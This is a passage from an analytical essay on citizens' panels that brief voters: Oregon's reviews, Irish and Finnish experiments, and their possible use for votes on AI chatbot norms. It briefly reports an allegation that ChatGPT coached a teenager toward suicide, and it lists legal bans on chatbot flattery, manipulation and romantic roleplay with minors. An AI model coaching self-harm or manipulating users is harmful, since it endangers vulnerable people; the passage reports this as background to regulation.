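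The researchers then tested three explanations. Readers might vote differently because they know more facts, because they trust the jury, or because they have considered other people's perspectives. The questionnaire contained ten factual questions and asked how far people trusted the jury as a source of information. To measure perspective-taking, it asked how long they had spent considering the proposals and worries of each side, and how sympathetic they felt toward people in very different circumstances. All three scores run from 0 to 1:

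| | Without the statement | With the statement | Points of the change in voting intention explained (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.50 | 0.61 | 3.9 (0.0 to 9.3) |
| Trust in the jury | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.1 (−4.6 to 4.4) |
| Perspective-taking | 0.46 | 0.57 | −0.4 (−4.2 to 2.6) |

The statement raised all three scores by about the same amount. Only knowledge seemed to be linked to the change in voting intentions, and Christensen and colleagues conclude that voters responded to what they had learned instead of deferring to the jury. The researchers regard this as encouraging for democracy.

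Knowledge accounts for only about 22 percent of the estimated effect, and the analysis leaves about 13 points of it unexplained. The researchers suggest that their model includes the main routes by which the statement affects votes, because the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant once they had added all three. But in such a small sample, a large effect can easily fall short of significance. The interval for the remaining effect runs from −3 to 30 points, so it could be zero or larger than the whole effect they found.

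The test of the routes is also less reliable than the main experiment. The researchers randomly assigned the statement, but they couldn't randomly assign knowledge or trust. People who scored well on the quiz may have differed from other residents in ways that also affected their votes. Christensen and colleagues calculated that a hidden factor with only a moderate influence (a correlation of 0.3) would cancel the result for knowledge. They consider such a factor implausible because the statement was randomly assigned, but that doesn't really address differences in knowledge that were not.

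Perhaps the arguments against the merger were more persuasive. A resident can find an argument convincing without doing any better on a factual quiz, and the statement contained answers to only three of the ten questions. Christensen and colleagues note that the arguments in favor were rather technical and focused on economic benefits. They present this as a sign that the statement may have been biased toward the merger, although its readers moved the other way.

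Trust played a small role here but may matter more in other reviews, because this jury gave readers no vote to follow. Readers can defer to the panel much more easily when an Oregon statement tells them how "21 of 24 panelists" voted.

### The Irish blasphemy experiment

The Irish constitution of 1937 made blasphemy an offense. On 26 October 2018 a large majority of voters approved removing the word "blasphemous" from the relevant article. The vote was mainly about the place of religion in public life. Suiter and colleagues expected this to be a hard test for a citizens' statement, since people tend to have fixed views on moral issues and strong feelings about those who disagree.

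The researchers surveyed 776 volunteers online in the two weeks before the vote. Everyone saw the wording of the proposed change, and a control group of 184 saw nothing else. The researchers randomly gave the others a short description of a mini-public that had studied the issue, together with its key findings (200 people), the arguments for and against (188) or both (204).

However, the researchers wrote the page, not an Oregon-style panel. They summarized the work of the Irish Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014, which had 66 randomly selected citizens, 33 politicians and a chair. The convention spent one weekend in November 2013 on blasphemy, and 61 percent of its members favored removing the offense. The researchers condensed its 39-page report into one page and sent the text to 15 of the citizen members. All 13 who replied agreed that it was a fair summary.

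That is a reasonable check on accuracy, but it's very different from having two dozen voters argue over every sentence. Politicians made up a third of the convention, while Oregon's rules reserve no seats for them. The convention had finished its work nearly five years before the referendum. The survey described the key findings as "produced" by the convention, although academics had selected and worded them. The experiment therefore tests whether readers respond to a page in the CIR format, but it can't show whether ordinary citizens could write a good one on a moral question.

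Respondents then judged six factual claims, such as that the Supreme Court had found the constitution's wording on blasphemy too vague. People who read the key findings did better than the control group on three of the six. People who read the arguments for and against, either with the findings or instead of them, scored lower on four of the six than people who read only the findings.

Suiter and colleagues suspect that opposing arguments confuse readers or make them cling to what they already think. A simpler explanation for the group that saw only the arguments is that they never saw the page with most of the answers. The result for the group that saw both is more worrying for the CIR, because Oregon's statements also combine findings with arguments. Those readers may have paid less attention to each fact because they had a longer page to read.

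The arguments did have one apparent benefit. Suiter and colleagues asked people how much compassion and sympathy they had felt when considering how blasphemy might affect people whose lives were very different from their own. Those who had read both the findings and the arguments reported more than the control group, but neither part had this effect alone. The researchers describe the result as greater empathy for the other side of the debate, but they didn't ask specifically about the other side. A secular voter might have been thinking of a devout neighbor, or of somebody in prison abroad for insulting a religion.

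Christensen and colleagues cite the study as an example of an effect on voting, but its published results cover only knowledge and empathy, not how people intended to vote.

### When the disagreement is about values

A statement can change votes without changing anybody's values. Gastil and Knobloch observed that everyone on the Measure 73 panel wanted both public safety and careful spending. The panelists disagreed about the value of longer prison sentences. A voter who supported the measure to prevent crime had a reason to switch to no, without caring any less about safety, when she read that longer sentences had no proven deterrent effect or that a 15-year-old could face 25 years in prison.

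Much of what looks like moral disagreement is probably of this kind, and here the evidence for the CIR is fairly good. It's much weaker for people who accept the same facts and still disagree. Someone who believes that a constitution should honor God won't change his mind just because blasphemy laws are hard to enforce. The Irish study is the only one of these experiments on a mainly moral question, and it has no results for votes, so we can't tell from it whether a statement would change his vote.

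A better test of a statement than whether it changes votes might be whether people who read it vote in line with their own values. Suiter and Reidy, two political scientists, compared three Irish referendums and found a closer match between voters' core values and their choices in the two that a mini-public had considered first, on same-sex marriage and abortion. This is encouraging, but many people already know where they stand on those subjects, so the match might have been close without a mini-public.

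Organizers also have to be careful about how they introduce a moral question to the panel. In 2010, panelists practiced on a sample issue in which costs and revenues played a large part. Gastil and Knobloch warned that this could put people in an economic frame of mind and so disadvantage a measure to protect nature, for instance. They recommended that moderators help panelists see which values they shared and where they ranked those values differently. If the panel does this well, it can explain the disagreement to voters instead of obscuring it with a list of facts.

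The Measure 73 experiment suggests that, in a vote on whether a chatbot should alert the emergency services when a user mentions suicide, a panel's page would influence undecided voters most. There is much less reason to expect it to sway someone who thinks a private conversation should never be reported, or someone who would accept any number of false alarms to save one life.

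## Should voters trust two dozen strangers?

Most voters who read a Citizens' Statement can't check it. They didn't hear the witnesses, and few will look up Oregon's prison budget to see whether the panel got a figure right. They have to put some trust in two dozen people who hold no office and face no penalty for a mistake.

Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, argue that trusting a small panel of citizens can be reasonable. Nobody has time to study every public question, so everyone relies on other people for most of them. A voter who trusts someone on a subject still uses her own judgment, because she has to decide whether that person shares her interests and is competent on the subject. She can be wrong about either.

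Institutions often make it easier to trust strangers. A patient without medical knowledge can trust a doctor if they have some confidence that somebody licenses doctors and removes the bad ones. Voters get much less help with political questions. Legislators and lobbyists usually know their subject but want a particular answer, while people with no stake in the answer rarely know much. Warren and Gastil propose mini-publics to fill this gap. Members are chosen by lottery, so nobody can campaign for a seat, and they learn the subject over several days of study. Voters could then treat the panel as a trusted information proxy.

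Gastil makes a similar case against relying on party endorsements, which mean little to the 42 percent of Americans who told Gallup that they identified with neither main party. In 2000 he proposed printing a score beside each candidate's name, which he compares to a batting average, to show how often the candidate had voted the same way as panels of randomly selected citizens. Candidates who avoided the ratings would have scored zero. A panel's vote on a ballot measure is a simpler cue of the same kind. A voter can use it to learn what people like her thought after studying the question, instead of relying on her party's view.

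The best evidence that voters use a mini-public this way comes from British Columbia. In 2004 the province convened a citizens' assembly with a man and a woman from each electoral district. After months of study, more than 90 percent of its members recommended a new voting system, which most voters knew little about. It won 57.7 percent in the 2005 referendum, short of the 60 percent it needed. Warren and Gastil cite a survey by Fred Cutler and colleagues in which voters seemed to ask who was proposing the system. About three-fifths mainly wanted to know whether the members were people like themselves. A more educated group also asked whether the members were competent. The more people knew about the assembly, the more likely they were to answer yes to these questions and to vote for its proposal.

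The province voted again in 2009, when the assembly had faded from memory, and support fell to 39 percent. Warren and Gastil think support fell because voters no longer had the assembly as a trusted proxy. They may be right, but much else can change in four years, and people who like a proposal may take more interest in the assembly behind it.

Oregonians trust their panels moderately. In 2012, according to Gastil, 36 percent of voters trusted the review "a lot" or completely, 54 percent trusted it a little and one in ten didn't trust it at all. They trusted the official texts in the pamphlet about as much. In an online survey of more than 1,000 voters in 2014, 48 percent rated the panels' judgments good or very good. The same share gave that rating to criminal juries, 36 percent gave it to the state legislature and 19 percent to Congress.

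Voters elsewhere seem warier. Már and Gastil found that respondents in three states were, on average, unsure whether to trust these panels or leaned toward distrust. People of color trusted the panels more than white respondents did, which counts against the suggestion that minority readers learn less from the statements because they doubt a mostly white panel.

### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont thinks voters have no good reason to adopt a mini-public's conclusion as their own. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont 2017) mainly argues against letting mini-publics make binding decisions, but her argument also applies to voters who follow a panel's recommendation in a referendum.

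Defenders of mini-publics claim that the panel mirrors the public and that study and discussion filter out ill-considered opinions. Lafont argues that the second claim undermines the first. The panelists may well think like the rest of the electorate at the start of the week, but if deliberation changes their minds, they no longer do by the end. Anyone who then presents their conclusion as the voice of the people attributes it to millions of people who never reached it.

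A defender could stop claiming that the panel resembles the public and rely instead on the quality of its reasoning. But Lafont asks why, if quality is what matters, voters should trust laypeople with a few days' training over real experts. She regards trusting the panel on this basis as just a more egalitarian form of "blind deference to experts".

Lafont also points out that a panel drawn from a divided public will usually be divided too. The panelists in the minority heard the same evidence and deliberated for just as long, so voters can't assume they would have sided with the majority. Somebody who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. Voters could study the panel's materials to find out which side shares their values, but Lafont says they would then be trusting themselves rather than the panel.

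A defender of the CIR can accept most of this. The Citizens' Statement gives reasons on both sides, and a voter who weighs them and makes up her own mind is using it as intended. She still has to trust the panel to report the facts honestly and leave out nothing important. But she can trust all 24 members to do that even if they split evenly on the measure, because honest reporting doesn't require them to share her values.

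Lafont's own alternative is close to what Oregon did in 2010. She discusses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of politicians who exploit a horrific crime to demand longer prison sentences. Pettit would put a commission that includes ordinary citizens in charge of sentencing. Lafont would rather inform all citizens, so that politicians can't manipulate them so easily. Oregon's review of Measure 73, another proposal for longer sentences, was an attempt to inform the public in this way.

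She also sees a use for mini-publics in challenging majority opinion. When a well-informed panel disagrees with the public, people have a reason to reconsider the question, though not to treat the panel's answer as authoritative. The first review is a strong example. Roughly seven in ten Oregonians supported Measure 73 beforehand, and the panel opposed it 21 to 3.

Warren defends deference more directly. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, an overview of the debate in the Deliberative Democracy Digest, summarizes his reply to Lafont. He would convene many mini-publics, so that people could follow the ones on issues they care about and knowingly trust the others. This is realistic about how much time people have, but it means that on most questions voters would accept a conclusion without examining the reasons, which is what Lafont objects to.

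### Do voters follow the panel or its reasons?

If most readers just copied the panel, the defense based on reasons would be weak. The British Columbia survey suggests that trust can influence votes directly, at least when a proposal is hard to understand and the assembly behind it is almost unanimous.

Voters elsewhere showed less sign of deference. In Korsholm, trust in the jury explained almost none of the change in voting intentions, although that jury made no recommendation. Most Oregonians who read a statement in 2010 couldn't correctly say which side the panel had taken, so they are very unlikely to have been deferring to it.

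*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports an Irish experiment in which 1,309 people read about an imaginary decision on a universal basic income. Some were told that a citizens' assembly had recommended for or against the scheme, but were given none of its arguments. They were no more likely to change their opinion of the scheme than people who read about a decision without an assembly. However, the assembly was fictional, and about a third of those who read about one couldn't recall what it had recommended.

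Gastil claims that voters "read past" the panel's vote to the substance of the statement. His evidence is that readers know more about the measure afterwards, but they could learn from the statement and still follow the panel's majority. Researchers could test his claim by giving randomly chosen voters the same statement either with or without the panel's vote, on a measure where the panel split heavily, and comparing how they intended to vote.

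### What a vote of 13 to 11 can show

The panel on medical marijuana dispensaries favored Measure 74 by 13 to 11, or 54 percent. If its members were a purely random sample of voters, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), would be √(0.54 × 0.46/24), or about 10 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from 34 to 74 percent. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives 35 to 72 percent. The vote is therefore compatible with a clear majority of voters on either side.

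Here are the Wilson intervals for four of Oregon's panels:

| | Panel, for and against | Support on the panel | Compatible support in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 73, mandatory sentences | 3–21 | 13% | 4–31% |
| Measure 74, marijuana dispensaries | 13–11 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Measure 85, corporate tax refunds | 19–5 | 79% | 60–91% |
| Measure 97, corporate tax | 11–9 | 55% | 34–74% |

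"Support in the population" here means the share of voters who would favor the measure if they had all gone through the same review. Nobody can observe that share, and it can be very far from current opinion, as Measure 73 shows.

The intervals are probably too narrow. Matching the panel to the electorate by party and age may reduce chance differences slightly, but the formula treats the 24 panelists as independent draws. They spent a week influencing each other, so one persuasive member could move several votes. They also all accepted the invitation, which most people don't.

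Even without these problems, small panels would often disagree with the majority of a fully informed public. If 55 percent of that public would oppose a measure, a random panel of 24 would still favor it about one time in four. A panel of that size has to split at least 17 to 7 before the 95 percent confidence interval excludes an even division. Four of the seven official Oregon panels met that threshold, two of them barely. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take nearly 400 people, too many to write a page together.

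### Should the statement show the vote?

Oregon's official panels published their votes, but the Portland panel didn't. The calculation above is one argument for leaving the vote out, since most readers won't know how little an 11 to 9 split proves. A printed vote also encourages the kind of deference Lafont objects to.

A panel's vote count can also misrepresent its analysis. The 2012 panel favored Measure 85 by 19 to 5, but Gastil notes that it opened its statement with a criticism. The measure set aside corporate tax refunds for schools, but legislators could move other money out of the school budget, so schools might not end up with more. A voter who saw only the vote count would have missed this criticism, which the panel thought was the most important thing for voters to know.

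Another worry is that voting spoils the panel's discussion because members start to defend positions. Veri and Niemeyer (2025) examined this in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a meta-analysis of 22 mini-publics with 427 participants. They measured reasoning by comparing every pair of participants. If two people largely agree about which considerations matter, they should also rank the policy options similarly, and a group scores higher the more consistently this holds. Scores rose by an average of 0.89 standard deviations from start to end, a large gain. Fourteen groups clearly improved and one clearly got worse.

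Veri and Niemeyer then looked for combinations of conditions that went with good or poor results. One combination that went with poor results included voting, a short process, no group-building exercises and little influence on the final decision. One case was Valsamoggia in Italy, where an improvised vote pushed participants into fixed positions.

This is weak evidence against voting in a CIR. The combination covered only a few cases, and none of the 22 groups was a CIR panel. Most Oregon panels met for longer, and their statements could influence a real election. No group in the sample combined voting with group-building, so the study can't show whether group-building would prevent the harm. Veri and Niemeyer even mention the CIR as a process that may encourage good reasoning, because its panels must write down their reasons.

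However, Warren and Gastil report that clear majorities in surveys in Colorado and Phoenix preferred a statement with a tally of the panel's votes. When a panel has turned 21 to 3 against a popular measure, the tally is useful to voters, and hiding it looks a bit paternalistic.

Organizers could meet most of these concerns by holding the vote only after the panel finishes the text, and printing the result at the bottom with a sentence on how easily another panel might have voted differently. They would need to decide to print the result before the review begins, because if they printed only lopsided votes, readers would soon learn that a missing vote means a close one. The number of panelists who agreed with each finding, as on the Measure 73 page, is probably more useful than the overall vote, because it shows which facts panelists disputed.

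### Who accepts, who steers and who checks

Random selection is less effective at keeping out people with strong agendas than Warren and Gastil expect, because the people invited choose whether to accept. Veri and Niemeyer cite research suggesting that outgoing people and those open to new experiences are more likely to take part when they expect to influence policy, while people who dislike conflict stay away. Besides paying panelists and matching them to the electorate, organizers could leave the measure's name out of the invitation, so that its strongest supporters and opponents aren't the quickest to reply.

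The organizers can steer a panel in many ways, such as by setting the agenda and helping draw up the list of witnesses. Public sessions, equal time for both sides and the panelists' own choice of witnesses limit this influence, but safeguards cost money. To save money in 2014, the organizers shortened the reviews, and the panels heard from advocates but not from neutral witnesses, which left the panels more dependent on the two campaigns.

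Campaigns can also put pressure on a review. Gastil recounts that when the case for Measure 73 began to fail, its advocates threatened to walk out and issued a press release attacking the review. A replacement recruited on the fourth day would have little time to prepare, so organizers would do better to have a substitute ready for each side from the start. A walkout would be harder for a panel on AI norms to handle, because AI developers control much of the evidence.

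Veri and Niemeyer's study gives some support for keeping advocates off the panel, as the CIR does. Groups of people with a direct stake in the issue reasoned poorly when their work strongly affected the decision, though only two of the 22 groups were of this kind.

The page can also contain mistakes. Gastil describes the statements as accurate and well balanced, but his own research team did the checking and used a modest standard. The panel's vote on each finding and the advocates' comments on the draft should catch errors, but the contradiction in the Measure 97 statement got through. Letting each side flag factual errors anywhere on the page, including in the other side's argument, would be an easy improvement. The state could also add corrections to the online pamphlet, but they would come too late for people who had already read the printed one.

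### When voters overrule a panel

When voters pass a measure that a panel opposed, as in 2010, the losing side might feel worse than if there had been no review, because the people who studied the question agreed with them. Germann and colleagues tested this in their basic income experiment. They asked participants for their opinion of the scheme, then told all of them that the final decision had gone the other way, either in parliament or in a referendum. A third of participants read about a process without a citizens' assembly, a third read that an assembly had agreed with them and been overruled, and a third read that an assembly had opposed them and been followed.

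Participants rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision from 0 to 10. The researchers' coefficients give these averages:

| | No assembly | Assembly followed | Assembly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, parliament decides | 4.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Fairness, referendum | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Acceptance, parliament decides | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Acceptance, referendum | 6.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 |

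Overruling the assembly did no measurable harm. The losers rated the process at least as highly as losers who had not read about an assembly. Holding a referendum made a bigger difference than convening an assembly, raising fairness ratings by about 1.5 points and acceptance ratings by about 1.1.

Germann and colleagues conclude that an assembly mostly helps when decision-makers follow its recommendation, and that this applies to referendums as well. Their averages don't support the claim about referendums very well. The process seemed much fairer when parliament followed the assembly than when it overruled it, but in a referendum, it made almost no difference whether voters followed the assembly. This may be chance, because the researchers found no significant difference between parliament and a referendum, whether the recommendation was followed or overruled. But it's plausible that people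 resent politicians for ignoring a citizens' panel more than they resent their fellow voters for doing so, as the researchers had expected.

An assembly improved ratings of the process almost entirely among people with little trust in politicians. Those with high trust rated the process about the same with or without one. Reviews may therefore most benefit the voters who are least satisfied with how politics works.

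These findings all come from one imaginary decision. Afterwards, 40 percent of participants couldn't correctly recall its outcome, but the main results held among those who remembered everything. Germann and colleagues mention a similar Belgian experiment on transport policy, where most of the benefit also came when decision-makers followed the panel. Neither study shows what happens if voters repeatedly overrule panels, which might eventually persuade people that the reviews are pointless.

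### Do reviews make voters more confident?

Seeing ordinary people handle a difficult law might somewhat encourage even voters who disagree with the panel. Political scientists distinguish internal efficacy, a person's belief that she can understand and take part in politics, from external efficacy, her belief that the government responds to people like her.

In *Emanating Effects*, Knobloch, Barthel and Gastil (2019) surveyed the same Oregon voters more than once during the 2010 campaign to look for changes in their internal and external efficacy. Knowing about the reviews increased external efficacy, while using the statements to decide how to vote increased internal efficacy. People who had seen more of the panels' work, or had more confidence in it, scored higher on both. A separate survey in 2012, which questioned people only once, found the same two associations.

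Following the same people over time is better than comparing readers with non-readers once, because it accounts for how confident each person was at the start. But voters still chose whether to read the statement, so a growing interest in politics during the campaign might have led some people both to read it and to become more confident.

The result may be compatible with the Measure 73 experiment, in which the panel's page left readers more hesitant than the official summary did. A voter may discover that a measure is more complicated than she thought and still become more confident that she can follow the argument. Warren and Gastil suggest that a trusted panel sometimes works as a signal to investigate further, and a voter needs some confidence in her own abilities to act on that signal.

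## Which public votes on AI norms exist for a panel to brief?

No binding mass vote on how an AI model should behave appears to have taken place, so for now a panel would have no vote to brief. Some cases have come close. Californians almost got to vote on chatbots for children in 2026, AI companies have asked thousands of people how their models should act, and Facebook once let its users vote on the site's rules.

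A panel needs four things from the vote it briefs. It needs a defined question, because two dozen people can't usefully spend four days on a text that somebody will rewrite the following week. It needs a known electorate, so that organizers can draw a sample from it and know where to send the panel's statement. It needs a date that leaves time to recruit the panel and to write and deliver the statement. It also needs a commitment to act on the result, since few people will study a question without one. The commitment doesn't have to be legally binding. Turnout in Korsholm's advisory referendum was high, presumably because people expected politicians to respect the outcome.

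### California's chatbot measures

Sponsors filed five initiatives on AI for California's November 2026 ballot, two of them about children and chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, filed one of the two in fall 2025, soon after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill the group had written. The measure would have barred minors from using certain chatbots and banned smartphones during the school day, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors*. It would also have set damages for harm caused by chatbots or social media.

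OpenAI filed a rival measure in December that largely repeated a law Newsom had signed in October. That law required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users with suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they were talking to an AI. Critics thought OpenAI was trying to block stronger rules, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

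If both measures had passed, a clause in the one with more votes would have canceled the other. According to Ballotpedia News, legislators could have amended the Common Sense law by a simple majority but would have needed two-thirds to amend OpenAI's. Few voters would have noticed this difference. A panel would have had to study both measures to help voters choose between them.

On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have made developers estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop targeting advertisements at children. It also contained several AI norms in the strict sense, which would have barred chatbots talking with children from simulating a romantic relationship, claiming to be sentient or encouraging isolation from family and friends. The sponsors dropped the smartphone ban, a ban on minors using chatbots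 capable of erotic conversation, and provisions for private lawsuits. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that the state attorney general would instead have enforced the law through financial penalties.

Even reporters had trouble establishing what kind of measure this was. CalMatters (2026) wrote that it needed 874,641 signatures, while Jefferson Public Radio ran the same story with a figure of 546,651 but still called it a constitutional amendment. The attorney general classified it as an ordinary statute, which needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes in the last election for governor, the lower figure. An amendment needs 8 percent, the higher figure. The difference matters to voters because a constitutional rule is much harder to change later.

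A panel could have started work once the official text was settled in February. The California Attorney General's summary, *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026), lists the main duties in a few lines, but it reduces the rules on romance and sentience to "reasonable steps" against "harmful, risky, or manipulative content for minors". Someone deciding whether to sign the petition couldn't tell from this phrase what a chatbot would have to refuse. Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* didn't help, because in April it still described OpenAI's original proposal right above the official summary of the joint one.

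The measure never qualified, so the state never had to prepare a voter guide for it. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media and one of the measure's sponsors, had said in January that ideally the legislature would quickly pass a similar law instead. Steve Padilla, the state senator behind the October law, also thought the matter belonged with lawmakers. Another critic told LAist that a law passed by voters would need a two-thirds vote to change, which could leave the state stuck with outdated rules when new dangers appeared.

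Legislators then wrote their own rules in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It passed the state senate 39 to 0 and the assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Companies are liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against outputs such as romantic roleplay, excessive flattery and emotional manipulation. The law also addresses the question about suicide and emergency calls. Its provisions include telling a parent when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, according to *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Families can sue over violations of several of the law's rules, a right that had been dropped from the joint ballot measure.

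California has binding rules on chatbot behavior, but voters didn't choose them directly. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes months of talks between the bill's authors and OpenAI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also taking part. Anthropic won an exemption on the grounds that it doesn't allow users under 18. A person familiar with the talks said they were occasionally heated but couldn't disclose which points caused the most trouble. In an Oregon review, the two sides would have argued those points in front of the panel.

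The other three initiatives would have put AI companies under closer supervision. Poornima Ramarao, whose late son had worked at OpenAI, filed one of them. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, filed the other two, which he wrote with legal help from chatbots. They would have created state watchdogs to hold AI companies to their promises about safety and public benefit. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reports that he withdrew them in February, citing "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI".

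OpenAI had asked California's campaign regulator to investigate Oldham's connections because his stepsister worked at Anthropic. Oldham said that was a coincidence, and Anthropic also opposed his measures. He admitted he had never meant to run a serious campaign, so OpenAI may have hastened the end of a campaign that had little chance anyway. Still, a well-funded company can put pressure on an amateur sponsor long before a panel could meet. If the sponsor then withdraws the measure, organizers can't review it, even if they could have found a substitute for a missing advocate.

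### What did reach the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 39 states decided 146 statewide measures. KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (2026) describes no measure on how a chatbot should behave. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* concludes that local votes on data centers were the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot.

At least 38 local jurisdictions voted on whether to restrict data centers, and most approved restrictions. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers above 25 megawatts, and voters in Hubbard, Ohio, banned all data centers. But in Harwood, North Dakota, 75 percent of voters rejected restrictions on industrial projects, including data centers.

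The local votes on data centers had everything a panel needs, and a review of one could be quite useful, because residents have to weigh tax revenue against noise, water use and electricity prices. But these were votes on land use. Banning a data center doesn't give a town any say in what AI models tell their users, and someone who likes chatbots may well vote against a data center next door.

### How companies have asked the public

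AI companies have put questions about model behavior to the public several times. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population by age, gender, income and region, helped write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. After receiving a short introduction to the task and a few example rules, they voted online on one another's proposals and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes.

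Anthropic kept the statements that had broad support across different groups of participants and trained an experimental model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had already written. In the company's own tests, the new model was as capable as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias. Anthropic didn't replace its product with the new model, but it later added a principle on disability rights, drawn from this research, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The change was real but small, and Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

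This method works well for finding common ground, but a rule that one group strongly supports and another strongly opposes drops out of the list. That makes the method much less useful for questions that divide people, which are usually the ones a society needs to vote on.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise concerned its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from 19 countries compared possible answers to sensitive requests and explained which they preferred. OpenAI looked for conflicts between these preferences and the document and turned them into proposed changes. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants judged the answers without days of study, so their preferences were much closer to raw than to informed. They also never saw the proposed changes as a text they could accept or reject.

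Meta has done the most to inform the people it consults. In 2023 it held a community forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. Before and after, they answered the same survey on subjects such as where chatbots should get their guidance and how humanlike they should be. A second forum in 2024 asked people in five other countries about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. In 2025 the Stanford lab ran another forum on agents for several companies, including Meta.

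These forums show how opinions change when people learn about a question, and panelists could start from the forums' briefing materials. But the forums consulted only the people who took part. Meta said the results would inform its work, a much weaker promise than agreeing in advance to follow them, and it's hard to trace any particular rule in its models to a forum.

A citizens' review would add little to any of these exercises in their current form, because organizers can brief a sample of 1,000 people directly, as Meta did. A separate panel and a one-page statement make sense only when far more people are voting than organizers could bring together for a discussion.

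### Facebook's votes

Facebook is the best precedent for a company putting its rules to a mass vote. Early in 2009, users protested against new terms of service that seemed to give the company permanent rights over their content. Facebook withdrew the terms and promised users a vote on future changes. It later specified that any proposed change drawing more than 7,000 comments would go to a vote. The result would bind the company if at least 30 percent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

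| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | New governing documents | Changes to privacy and site rules | Changes that would end the votes |
| Votes cast | About 666,000 | About 343,000 | About 669,000 |
| Share of users | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Result | About 74% in favor | 87% against | 88% against |
| What Facebook did | Adopted them | Adopted them | Ended the votes |

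Turnout never came close to the 30 percent threshold. Facebook had about a billion users by the end of 2012, so a binding result would have required some 300 million votes, about 450 times the number cast. The rule also favored the company, because users who had never heard of the vote raised the number of votes required just as much as users who deliberately stayed away. Low turnout for either reason left the decision to Facebook, which twice went ahead against the wishes of nearly nine in ten voters.

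Facebook said it had outgrown the system, which rewarded the number of comments over their quality. This was a fair criticism of the 7,000-comment trigger for a vote, since campaigners could reach it by asking people to paste the same sentence. But it was a reason to improve the trigger rather than to stop holding votes.

Users could read the proposed documents and Facebook's explanations of them, and outside groups campaigned on some of the changes, but users had no independent summary. A citizens' panel could have written one, but it couldn't have fixed the main problem, which was that almost nobody voted. An AI company that copied Facebook's turnout threshold would probably get the same result, even with an excellent panel statement. It would do better to commit to honoring the result of a vote by a smaller, defined electorate, or to set a threshold that a real campaign could reach.

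### Are these exercises democratic?

People can be asked about a model's rules without getting to choose them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) discusses a charge by the philosophers Schuster and Kilov that current proposals for democratic alignment all use undemocratic procedures.

Schuster and Kilov criticize three ways of training a model. The first is to collect many people's moral judgments about particular cases and train the model on them. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the ones the raters prefer. The third is constitutional AI, the method used in Anthropic's experiment.

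Steingrüber and Baum reply that the charge mixes up two problems. Developers use these techniques to solve the technical problem of getting norms into a model. Who should choose the norms is a separate question, and all three techniques work with norms chosen by experts or by the public. Engineers would train a model in much the same way whether a committee of ethicists wrote its constitution or millions of people voted on it.

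The reply seems right about the techniques, but it doesn't settle whether the companies' exercises are democratic. Steingrüber and Baum warn that an approach may be democratic in name only, depending on how it turns people's input into norms. They accept voting, selection by lot and deliberation as suitable procedures if organizers carry them out properly. Anthropic's participants voted and Meta's deliberated, but the companies chose the questions, interpreted the answers and remained free to ignore them. The exercises were therefore good consultation, but calling them democratic decisions would be an exaggeration.

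According to Steingrüber and Baum, the case for preferring a public vote to expert judgment starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about which norms are right, and even about whether there is a right answer. Developers therefore can't justify a norm to a user who dislikes it by proving that it is correct. Supporters of democratic approaches want to offer that user a political justification instead, namely that everyone affected had a say.

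They think the most promising form of this argument is that a model's norms might otherwise coerce its users illegitimately. Supporters would have to defend the claims that a chatbot's rules can coerce people, that this would be illegitimate, that a democratic procedure would make it legitimate, and that experts couldn't achieve the same. The first claim is doubtful as long as dissatisfied users can switch to another chatbot. It becomes much more plausible if one company dominates the market or if people depend on a model at work or in a government office.

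Another argument is that large groups are more likely to get the answer right. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is almost always wrong.

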